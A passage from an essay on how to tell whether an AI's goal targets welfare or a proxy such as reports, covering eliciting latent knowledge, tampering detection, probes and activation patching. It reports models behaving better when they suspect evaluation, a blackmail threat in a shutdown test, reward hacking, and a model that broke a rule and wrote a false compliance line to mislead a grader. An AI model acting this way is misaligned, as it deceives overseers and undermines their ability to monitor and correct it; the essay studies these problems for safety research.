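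Even then, a test score isn't the reward from training. In ordinary use nobody is updating the network, and there may be no reward number. A model could have the goal of making checks pass, much as the CoinRun agent apparently headed for the end of the level, without having any goal about the number that the training algorithm recorded. Benchmarks that measure cheating can distinguish doing the task from passing the check, but not passing the check from receiving the reward. A high cheating rate is therefore evidence for a goal about a proxy, but only weak evidence for Cohen's proximal model.

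### What behavioural tests leave open

A behavioural test can only rule out goals that predict different behaviour from what the agent does in that test. When the CoinRun agent ignored the coin, it showed that it wasn't simply pursuing coins, but it might have been pursuing the end of the level, the wall there or movement to the right. Telling these goals apart requires further tests.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this problem is very hard to solve in general, because people can always describe a goal in more detail. A player might aim to win a tennis match, or to win it in less than a certain time. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only the protein in it. If ten conditions always held in training, and a goal could include or leave out each of them, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 goals would fit the training equally well. A test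 with two possible results can at best halve the number, so we would need ten perfect tests to find the right goal, and for real goals we don't have a list of the conditions to test.

Designers rarely need to know everything about a goal. They may want to know only whether the assistant would coach residents, and a test can answer that question even if it leaves hundreds of other descriptions of the goal open. But the next important difference may be one that nobody thought to test.

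Behaviour can also fail to reveal a system's goal when the system is unable to achieve it. The same paper describes a hypothetical mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random looks just like searching for cheese. Similarly, a model that never cheats may prefer honest work or may have failed to spot the loophole. One proposal the paper discusses is to measure what a system can do, and then how far it uses those abilities for a given task. For cheating, this would mean checking whether a model can find the loophole when asked.

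What a behavioural test can show depends on which of the three grades of indistinguishability applies. If target and proxy were merely confounded in training, experimenters can separate them and observe what the system does, as they did with the coin. But if the assistant receives only button presses, it will treat a polite "yes" and a sincere one alike, whatever its goal, so comparing its responses to the two residents would reveal nothing about which goal it has.

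Experimenters could instead offer the assistant an option that advances only one of the goals. In the earlier calculation, an assistant that valued welfare sent a nurse even though the resident had pressed "yes". An assistant that valued the button press would already have had what it wanted, and sending a nurse would only have made the outcome worse by its standards. So the two goals can lead to different behaviour even though the assistant can't tell which residents are lying. The test works only if the assistant's world model represents welfare. There are also other possible explanations for sending the nurse. The assistant might do it to get more "yes" presses later, or because its designers seemed to approve of caution.

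A system may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues mention an example from 2001, in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. If the care assistant helped residents only on evenings when it expected an inspection, every inspection would suggest that its goal was about welfare.

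Recent models' written reasoning during tests often mentions being evaluated, but this doesn't always improve their results. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

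What the models thought the test was measuring seemed to matter more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The models may have been aiming at whatever they thought the graders wanted, as an agent with a goal about approval would. But a model that sincerely wanted to act safely might also ignore a warning that it mistook for an attacker's trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the test cases to real ones.

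For some models the size of the effect isn't known. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Reading what models write as they work may become a less useful way to find out. The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

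Anthropic has tried to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a simulated office in which a model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did until researchers switched off internal activity associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional". It then threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, although switching off this activity may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning.

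## Looking for internal states that track the target

The care assistant could choose its plans by residents' reports while another part of the network registers how the residents really are. Suppose S comes on when a resident says "I'm fine" only to be polite, but a different state, T, stays off because the network has picked up the flat tone. The network then represents the difference between target and proxy, so at worst the two were confounded in training. Because T exists, the developers could connect the planner to it or try to get the network to report what it registers.

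### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the problem of extracting such information its usual name and best-known example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A learned *predictor* takes what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People can't follow many of the action sequences, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

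Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would help, but ARC doesn't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might make all their footage look normal. But the predictor could hardly forecast the video from a tampered camera unless something inside it reflected the tampering. So developers could add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy scenarios, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure of the answers, and hope its answers stay truthful in scenarios that people can't judge.

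Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position, checks whether it is inside the vault, and answers. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

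Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data don't favour either. But when a plan is good enough to fool people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 scenarios, training penalises a perfect translator 100 times and a perfect simulator never. Polite lies favoured Cohen's proximal model for the same reason.

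In the care home, a reporter that answers "Is Mrs Hall well?" might translate T, or it might predict what a nurse would conclude from the day's records. ARC limits its problem to questions that the model understands and that have clear right or wrong answers, such as whether the diamond has left the room. Questions about welfare often have less clear answers, so a method that works for diamonds may not be enough for the care home.

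### A remedy and its counterexample

ARC studies the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a coherent case in which the method would produce a bad reporter.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. If the observer is equally likely to think of any three vulnerabilities, those three include the exploited one only 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates the observer would get most of these cases wrong, so training would penalise it.

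The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. This reporter gives the operator's answer whenever the predictor's knowledge would have led to that answer, so the translator no longer has an advantage. But if the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about, the careful observer would miss it too, and the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

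The same thing could happen in the care home. A nurse who had secretly coached some residents could correctly label the evenings involved. Those labels would penalise a reporter that imitated the residents' families, but not one that reasoned like an excellent nurse. The two kinds of reporter would give different answers on evenings when residents had taken a drug whose effects no nurse understood, but nobody could label those evenings.

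Christiano and colleagues next consider having AI assistants teach people more science. The breaker answers that training a network may be a more efficient way to discover things than any process people can follow, so the vault's AI could still know more than they do. The last proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model might have no variable for "diamond", which is Wentworth's pointers problem again.

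These cases show that a method can fail, but not that it usually would. ARC finds it plausible that a reporter can answer most easily by translating information already in the predictor's internal states. But ARC wants methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes, so it also looks for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator when both reporters fit the data.

### Detecting tampered measurements

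A narrower task is to detect tampering without getting the network to answer questions. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested methods for this on four collections of texts in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each text came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. Sometimes all the measurements were positive because the outcome had occurred, and sometimes because of tampering. The task was to tell these cases apart, given a language model that predicted the measurements accurately. The methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections but didn't reach the best possible performance.

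The earlier sedative example has this structure. Five good signs may mean that a resident is well or that she has had the drug. If the network predicts the signs accurately in both cases, it may well represent the drug somewhere. A detector would then only have to detect that the same prediction had a different source, and it wouldn't need a concept of welfare. But an unusual source isn't always tampering, since a grandchild's first visit might also produce five good signs in a way that was new to the detector.

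### What makes a state represent the target

Finding T is a different task from finding out what T is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern of activity inside a network and for the property the pattern stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the *vehicle* and distinguish it from its content.

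Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that many theories of content rely on information, use or both. Use-based theories hold that a state represents whatever it directs the system's further processing and behaviour towards. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

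Jacqueline Harding adds the condition that the state must be able to misrepresent. Chalmers thinks this condition tests whether a theory of content is adequate, more than it determines what a particular state is about. It is also hard to check on its own, since whether the state is ever mistaken depends on what it is about.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting a representation in a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity requires the representation to work consistently across subjects. If T registered sore hips but not loneliness, it would be better described as a state about pain.

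A state can be about welfare without being a goal. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even finding a complete sentence wouldn't show that it is a goal, because the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Chalmers calls believing, wanting and supposing *propositional attitudes*, and the project of finding them inside AI systems *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term aim is a "thought log", which for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen will achieve it. For the care assistant, the entry "Belief: Mrs Hall is unwell" would show that the network has the information, but we would need "Goal: residents are well" to show that it aims at the target.

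If externalism is right, activity inside the network may not be enough to determine what to write in the log. The two identical assistants described earlier, one trained on candid reports and the other on an instrument that measured welfare, would have the same activity. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or using descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. He expects these descriptions to lose little explanatory power in most cases. In the care home, however, they could fail to distinguish welfare from reports, because "the condition around here that goes with a yes" fits both.

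### What probes can establish

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. To look for a state about cats, they record the network's activity on pictures with and without cats, then train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the activity carries information about cats.

Suppose nurses examine the care home's residents on 1,000 evenings to give the experimenters labels for welfare. With the original numbers, reports don't match welfare on 100 of these evenings. The experimenters compare a probe that reads S with one that reads T, where T matches the nurses' labels 80% of the time whatever the resident reports.

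| | Correct about welfare on all 1,000 evenings | Correct on the 100 evenings when report and welfare disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads S | 860 | 5 |
| Probe that reads T | 800 | 80 |

S scores better overall even though it carries no information about welfare beyond what is in the report. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore pick the wrong state. The choice should depend on the evenings when target and proxy differ, but a random sample contains few of them.

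Chalmers notes that probes need labels for the truth, which are easy to get in a board game but hard in realistic settings. This problem is especially serious when the target is hidden. If the designers had only residents' reports to train a probe on, the probe would learn to find S.

The same difficulty affects whole patterns of activity. Researchers have found that one direction in a language model's activity can track when the events in its input took place. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another. For instance, an internal ranking of residents might match their ranking by welfare only because it matches their ranking by how positively they report, and those two rankings are similar.

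According to Williams, a match can help determine content if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. To use this test to identify the assistant's goal, we would already need to know its task, because whether the assistant succeeds when it coaches a resident depends on whether its task is to improve welfare or to improve reports. We can therefore use the test to find which match helps the assistant with a given task, but not which of these two tasks is its goal.

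### What interventions add

A probe may also find information that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses a state, researchers change the state and see how the network's behavior changes. A well-known experiment did this with a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes could read from the model's activity whether a black piece was on a certain square. When researchers altered the activity to encode a white piece there, the model chose moves that better fit a board with a white piece on that square.

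In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an exact account of what such experiments can show. They consider a small neural network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. We might guess that it checks whether the first two inputs are equal, then whether the last two are equal, and finally whether those two checks gave the same result.

On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the checks disagree. On 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs are equal, so the checks agree. We can run the network on the first input but copy in the activity that carried the result for the second pair when it ran on the other input. If our guess is right, the output should change to "agree", even though the last two inputs still differ. This is *activation patching*. The guess is a correct *causal abstraction* of the network if it predicts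 the result of every intervention of the relevant kind. In symbols,

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)),

where *L* is the network, *H* is the simpler description, *i* is a change to the network, ω(*i*) is the matching change to the description, and τ translates the network's states into the description's terms.

Intervening on a state establishes what part it plays in a computation, but doesn't by itself determine what the state is about. The same circuit could compare residents' reports or instrument readings, and every intervention would have the same effect. Similarly, if experimenters switch S off and the assistant calls a nurse, they learn that S matters to its plans, but not whether it called because it now took the resident to be unwell or because it now expected her to complain.

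Interventions can also suggest that a model has a more general belief than it does. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed only some of the behaviour we would expect from the belief.

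### Reading and altering the assistant's states

A good experiment on the care assistant would combine the two methods. The experimenters would first collect evenings on which residents' reports differ from their welfare, and look for an internal state that follows welfare. They would need some residents who are well but complain and others who are unwell but politely say they are fine. With only the second group, a state that was simply off more often could be mistaken for one that tracks welfare.

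If the experimenters find T, they must then test whether the planner uses it. The assistant chooses between plans by predicting their results, so the experimenters should alter those predictions. After the nurse's news about coaching, the assistant expects more residents to report being well after the volunteer visits than after the walks, but more to actually be well after the walks. The experimenters swap the two plans' predicted values of T and leave the predicted values of S alone. They then restore T and swap the values of S.

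| | Plan before any change | After exchanging T | After exchanging S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that plans by welfare | Walks | Visits | Walks |
| Assistant that plans by reports | Visits | Visits | Walks |

An assistant that plans using reports may still have an internal state, T, that tracks the target. If its developers find T, they know the network can detect the target, and they might fix the failure by making the planner use T. If they find no such state, the network may not represent the difference between the target and the reports, or their probe may be too simple to find it.

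The result would be much stronger evidence than a correlation, but T could still be about something other than welfare. It might respond only to the flat tone, which the experimenters could test with a resident whose voice is always flat, even on good days. Or T might track what a nurse would conclude, since nurses supplied the labels. This is another form of the human simulator. To tell whether T tracks welfare or the nurses' conclusions, the experimenters need evenings when the nurses were wrong, such as when they missed a fracture that an X-ray later revealed. As with behavioural tests, each check excludes one alternative and leaves others. But by examining internal states, experimenters can find information the assistant has but never acts on, and can change one state while holding others fixed, which behavioural tests don't allow.

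If experimenters set S and T to a combination that never occurs naturally, they may learn little from the assistant's response about how it normally plans. Activation patching reduces this problem by using values the network produces on real inputs, but two values that are each ordinary can still make an unusual pair.

### Reading beliefs and cheating in language models

Nobody has made this whole comparison for something like welfare, but researchers have done parts of it with large language models. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* links patterns of internal activity to words that the model may never write. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital,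 language, continent and currency. One state therefore supported several inferences, which is better evidence of a general concept than a change in a single answer.

The lens also showed signs of cheating in a model that researchers had trained to hack rewards. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active during ordinary coding tasks, although the model's visible behaviour looked normal. None of these words were active in a comparison model. This suggests that the first model represented a difference between doing a task and appearing to do it. It doesn't show which one the model was aiming for, since a model could use a concept of fraud either to avoid fraud or to commit it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that finds the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

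Another tool describes a model's internal activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the description and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from it. The description earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method is indirect because researchers don't know what the activity encodes and so can't grade the descriptions directly. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

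In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The descriptions of its activity included the reward for even numbers and the possibility that the situation was a test. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the edit back into activity, and added it to the model at a single point in the prompt. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random change did.

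This combines reading a state with altering it, and is good evidence that the model's belief about the reward influenced its answer. The model clearly had the information it needed to do what the user asked. But the edit changed a belief, not a goal. A model that wanted reward would respond this way, and so would one that took the formula as an instruction from the operator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the behaviour was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

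They report a more natural case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (reusable pieces of code), but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Nothing in its written output explained why, but descriptions of its internal activity presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. If those descriptions are right, the model knew that its script broke the rule and faked a sign of compliance.

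Researchers have also looked for internal signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted the model as suspicious if the description at any point mentioned this suspicion. This flagged only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. Suspicion appeared more often in real tests, even where the model had written nothing about it, and fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They can't observe the model's true belief, so they change something that should affect it and check whether the measure changes as expected.

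Altering this suspicion can change what a model does, as it did in the blackmail test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers subtracted the activity associated with recognising a test, the rate of such behaviour rose to about 8%. So the model was using this information, which a probe alone couldn't have established.

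### How far to trust the readings

These tools can produce false sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model was reading, since those can be compared with the text itself. They found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. For example, when the model reads a passage on Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several points in the text were also more likely to be true.

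Nobody can check claims about a model's beliefs and aims in this way, so trusting them means generalising from questions people can answer to questions they can't, as with ARC's reporter. One advantage of the new tools is that the main stage of their training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than agreement with a person's judgement. But this reward can't always separate the target from the proxy. If the care assistant's activity is the same whether a resident is contented or just being polite, the tool might write either "the resident is well" or "the resident reports being well", because both could allow equally accurate reconstruction.

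In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

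### When the target is unobservable

In ARC's problem, the network has information that its overseers lack. In the care home with the button, the network may have no such information. It receives the same signal from a polite "yes" as from a sincere one, so its internal states can differ between the two only by chance. Of the 500 residents who press "yes", 450 are well and 50 are not. A probe that always outputs "well" is correct for 90% of them but misses all 50 who are unwell, and no better probe is possible, however large the network is.

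Experimenters could still intervene on the assistant's internal states to learn whether it acts on an estimate of something it doesn't observe. The assistant might have a variable for the probability that a resident is well, with a value of 0.9 after every "yes". In the earlier calculation, sending a nurse, at 0.95, was therefore the better choice. If experimenters raised the variable to 0.99, an assistant that used it to plan should leave the resident alone, while an assistant that cared only about the button press would have no reason to change its plan.

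They couldn't confirm that the variable represents welfare by comparing it with residents' actual condition, because its value is the same for all 500 residents. It might instead estimate physical comfort, or anything else that a nurse's visit would improve. To find out, they would have to look at how the variable fits into the rest of the assistant's model, including how the assistant expects a sedative or a friend's visit to affect it, and whether the assistant also uses it when writing about people being well.

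## Whether the referent makes a difference to behaviour and safety

Suppose developers have traced everything inside the care assistant and still disagree about whether its goal is about welfare or reports. They might wonder why it matters who is right, since the network and its inputs determine what the assistant will do.

### The argument from identical internal states

The case for ignoring the referent has two premises:

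1. What a system does depends only on its inputs and internal states.
2. The assistant's inputs and internal states are the same whether its goal is about welfare or reports.
3. So the assistant does the same things whichever its goal is about.

We can write the first premise as a pair of rules. At each step *t*, the system receives an input *x* and is in an internal state *s*, which includes its parameters. It then acts and moves to a new state:

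action at *t* = π(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ).

The referent appears in neither rule. If two systems follow the same rules, start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they act alike at every step or, if the rules involve chance, have the same probability of each action. This premise is hard to deny for software. Developers who decide that a network's goal is wrong can retrain it, but they do so by changing *s*.

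The second premise is true of the two assistants trained on identical numbers, which came from candid reports for one and from an instrument that measured welfare for the other. If we moved both to a home full of polite residents, they would make the same mistakes. So even if their histories give them different goals, that is no reason to trust one more than the other.

But people who ask what an assistant's goal is about usually want to know which of two differently organised networks they have, and are rarely comparing exact duplicates. Assistant A planned with its concept of welfare and assistant B planned with S, so their internal states differed, and they made different recommendations once they learned about the coaching. The second premise is usually false in this way when target and proxy are confounded only in training, because many different networks fit the training data and they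 can behave differently once target and proxy diverge.

The premise holds only if nothing inside the assistant, such as a separate estimate of welfare, could make one goal rather than the other guide its plans. It is not enough that the difference is unrepresented or unobservable. That means nothing inside the assistant distinguishes a polite resident from a contented one, but the premise is about whether anything distinguishes the two goals. In the home with the button, for example, only an assistant that values welfare sends a nurse after a "yes", because it contains a variable that an assistant valuing button presses doesn't need.

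### Whether wide content can cause behaviour

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. *Narrow* content depends only on what is inside a person, while *wide* or *broad* content also depends on their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out Fodor's 1987 argument that the content that explains behaviour must be narrow. He argued that beliefs and desires cause behaviour through their content, and that a thing's power to cause effects must belong to the thing itself. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but the astronaut isn't stronger for that, because strength has to be compared in the same place. Someone on Earth and their duplicate on Twin Earth would also do the same things if they were in the same place, although one thinks about water and the other about XYZ.

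Fodor illustrated the point with a coin, as *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* describes. In his example, every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" while a certain dime lies heads up and a "T-particle" while it lies tails up. Turning the dime over changes every particle's kind but doesn't change how any particle moves. Fodor thought it would be mad to use these kinds to explain anything in physics.

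Some relations do affect what a thing can do, though. Being a planet is a relation to a star, and it affects what the planet might collide with. Fodor therefore proposed in 1991 that a difference between two causes isn't a difference in causal power if it is linked by definition to the difference in their effects. Someone who thinks about water drills for water, and their duplicate drills for XYZ, but these actions differ only because we describe them by the thought behind them. One assistant arranges a walk to make a resident well, and its duplicate arranges the same walk to get a "yes", but again only our descriptions of the actions differ.

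Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, replies to Fodor with an example about a quiz show. Two exact duplicates live in different communities. In one, "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite, and in the other it covers only jadeite. Each contestant sees a piece of nephrite and answers, "The stone is jade." The answer is correct only in the first community, so the first contestant wins the grand prize and can retire, while the second goes back to work. Their beliefs differ only in wide content, and a belief about jade does not by definition lead to a prize, so the case passes Fodor's test.

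It is less clear that the beliefs' content causes the difference. The hosts apply their community's rule for the word "jade", and that rule also gives the contestants' beliefs their different contents. The rule could explain both differences without the content having any effect. Similarly, a regulator could read the training records of the two identical assistants and license only the one trained on the instrument. Their training histories would then affect what happened to them, but they would behave identically until the regulator intervened.

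The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports another reply, that relations to distant things can influence behaviour indirectly. Residents' lies during training did influence the care assistant in this way, by helping to shape its network, but that influence now reaches its behaviour through its parameters. *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* describes the corresponding view of people, that history and environment matter to psychology only through their effects on a person's internal states.

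Wide content might still explain behaviour without producing it. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who discuss such content in *Functionalism and Broad Content*, developed the idea of a *program explanation*. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules break it. The boiling still explains the crack, because once the water boiled, some molecules or other were nearly certain to break the glass. In the same way, "it aims at welfare" could explain why an assistant responds to a nurse's warning, an X-ray and a daughter's worried phone call. Many different networks could have that aim, and each would contain some state that produced these responses. Developers can use such an explanation to make predictions without knowing the details of the network. But the explanation can't account for a difference between exact duplicates, since they behave the same way.

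### Errors, successes and repairs

Burge answered Fodor by pointing out that we often classify causes by their normal surroundings. If an organ that pumps waste were so like a heart that a surgeon could swap them, it would still be reasonable to count them as different organs. The distinction matters to a doctor because it determines what counts as the organ failing.

The referent of a goal affects what kind of failure has occurred. Suppose a user says "yes" out of politeness and an assistant takes the answer at face value. If the assistant aims at the user's welfare, it has made an error, but if it aims at the user's reports, it has achieved a goal its designers didn't want. The designers would be unhappy either way, but the two cases would need different fixes.

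If they added a detector that listens for the flat tone of a polite answer, it would make an assistant that aims at welfare better and one that aims at reports worse. Of 500 residents who say yes, the detector flags 85: 40 of the 50 who are unwell (80%) and 45 of the 450 who are well (10%). An assistant that aims at welfare can send a nurse to all 85 and find 40 of the 50 who need help. An assistant that aims at reports learns which residents tend to say yes even when they are unwell, and could move staff from those residents to others whose answers depend more on how they feel.

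To repair the second assistant, designers have to change what it aims at, perhaps by rewarding it for nurses' findings instead of reports. The first assistant doesn't need this repair, and the new training might make it worse by teaching it to aim at the findings themselves.

A sceptic can accept all this and correctly reply that the network's organisation, not its referent, determines which repair will work. The tone detector would have the same effect on both of the identical assistants, even if one made errors about welfare and the other succeeded at raising reports. An engineer who knew only that their referents differed couldn't use that to choose a repair. Knowing the referent helps with repairs when it is a guide to how the network is organised. Designers also don't need to know the referent to know what they want, because they already judge the assistant by whether residents are well.

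### Keeping a reference in place

Assistants that have behaved alike so far may respond differently when the target and the proxy diverge. The AI researcher Ramana Kumar considers this kind of response central to autonomy.

His example is a laptop's battery indicator that reads 84%. The reading means several things: that certain pixels are lit, that the program drawing the text received the number 84, that the battery's controller calculated 84%, and that the battery is about 84% charged. The more local meanings are usually more robust because fewer things can disrupt them. For example, if the current sensor were faulty, the reading would no longer reliably indicate the charge, but it would still be a good guide to which pixels are lit.

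A laptop's battery reading continues to represent the battery's charge only because the laptop corrects for noise and drift. Its controller might combine several measurements of current with a record of when the battery was last full. Kumar calls this *reference maintenance*. The corrections all aim to keep the reading in line with the charge, and the charge determines which readings count as faulty or faked. The laptop's engineers planned these corrections in advance, but Kumar argues that an autonomous system has to maintain its own references as the world changes.

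Suppose one assistant in the care home keeps track of log entries, another of residents' reports, and a third of residents' welfare. All three might make the same plans at first. Then the log starts to miscopy one report in ten, and residents become politer, so that only 60% of those who say yes are well, instead of 90%. The first assistant does nothing about either change. The second checks the log against recordings of the evening question and corrects the copying errors, but it has no reason to respond to the politeness. The third corrects the copying errors too, and also asks a nurse to examine a few residents each month. Based on the results, it lowers its estimate of the probability that a resident who says yes is well from 0.9 to 0.6.

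This suggests that we could find out what an assistant's states are about by breaking a link in the chain and seeing whether the assistant tries to restore it. This test can favour a distant cause, whereas Fodor's asymmetric dependence, which also involved breaking links, favoured the nearest cause because more distant ones act through it. The account also fits the first premise of the argument from identical states, because a tendency to restore a link is part of how the network works, so exact duplicates share it.

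However, every check relies on some further sign of the target. An assistant that adjusts its estimates to match nurses' findings may be tracking those findings rather than what they indicate. In the home with the button, the assistant can check its estimate only if it can ask for another source of evidence.

Kumar also thinks that reference maintenance partly creates the referent, by settling where its boundaries lie. An assistant might keep correcting itself towards some mixture of calm and sociable evenings that no human concept matches. If it maintained that referent very robustly, it might treat a doctor's correction about what welfare involves as a disturbance to cancel out. So being better at reference maintenance makes a system safer only if it maintains a suitable referent and people can still correct it.

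### If there is no fact of the matter

Perhaps S isn't determinately about welfare or about reports. Dennett took this view of the frog and didn't think the indeterminacy was a serious problem. Petersen has grown more sympathetic to him, and also points out that a superintelligent system that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything else would be no less dangerous if philosophers decided it had no genuine values.

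Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends indeterminacy within teleosemantics. Small moving things, flies and food all help explain why the frog's snapping succeeded in the past. Philosophers agree on this explanation but disagree about which of the three is the content of the frog's state. Bergman thinks the best explanation of their disagreement is that no single answer is right. On this view, the state has several contents, and each helps explain something different. In the care assistant, "reports" would explain what turns S on, and "welfare" would help explain how acting on S earned reward when the assistant could raise reports only by helping people.

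Disagreement is fairly weak evidence of indeterminacy, because some of the philosophers could be wrong. But the view has the advantage of explaining why each side's answer seems attractive.

Indeterminacy doesn't imply that a state can be about anything. Nobody thinks the frog's state represents distant helicopters. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, compares the state to a vague word such as "bald", which has unclear cases but clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. He concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but still defends indeterminacy. He calls the set of a state's possible contents its *indeterminacy profile*, and asks whether these contents can do what we expect of content, which is to set a standard for mistakes, make sense of behaviour, and be conditions that the state carries information about.

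The effect on claims about alignment depends on how often the candidate contents differ on whether the goal is satisfied. Suppose the assistant's goal has two candidate contents, that a resident is well and that the resident reports being well. With the original numbers, out of 1,000 evenings, the goal is satisfied on both readings on 450 and on neither on another 450. On the remaining 100, there is no single answer to whether it is satisfied. When the assistant coaches residents, 30% of them are unwell but say yes and 5% are well but say no, so the share of cases with no single answer rises from 10% to 35%. Calling the assistant aligned because one candidate is the resident's welfare would ignore this increase, which the assistant itself caused. It would be safer to call a goal aligned only if every candidate content would be acceptable as an aim, and getting residents to report being well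 would not be.

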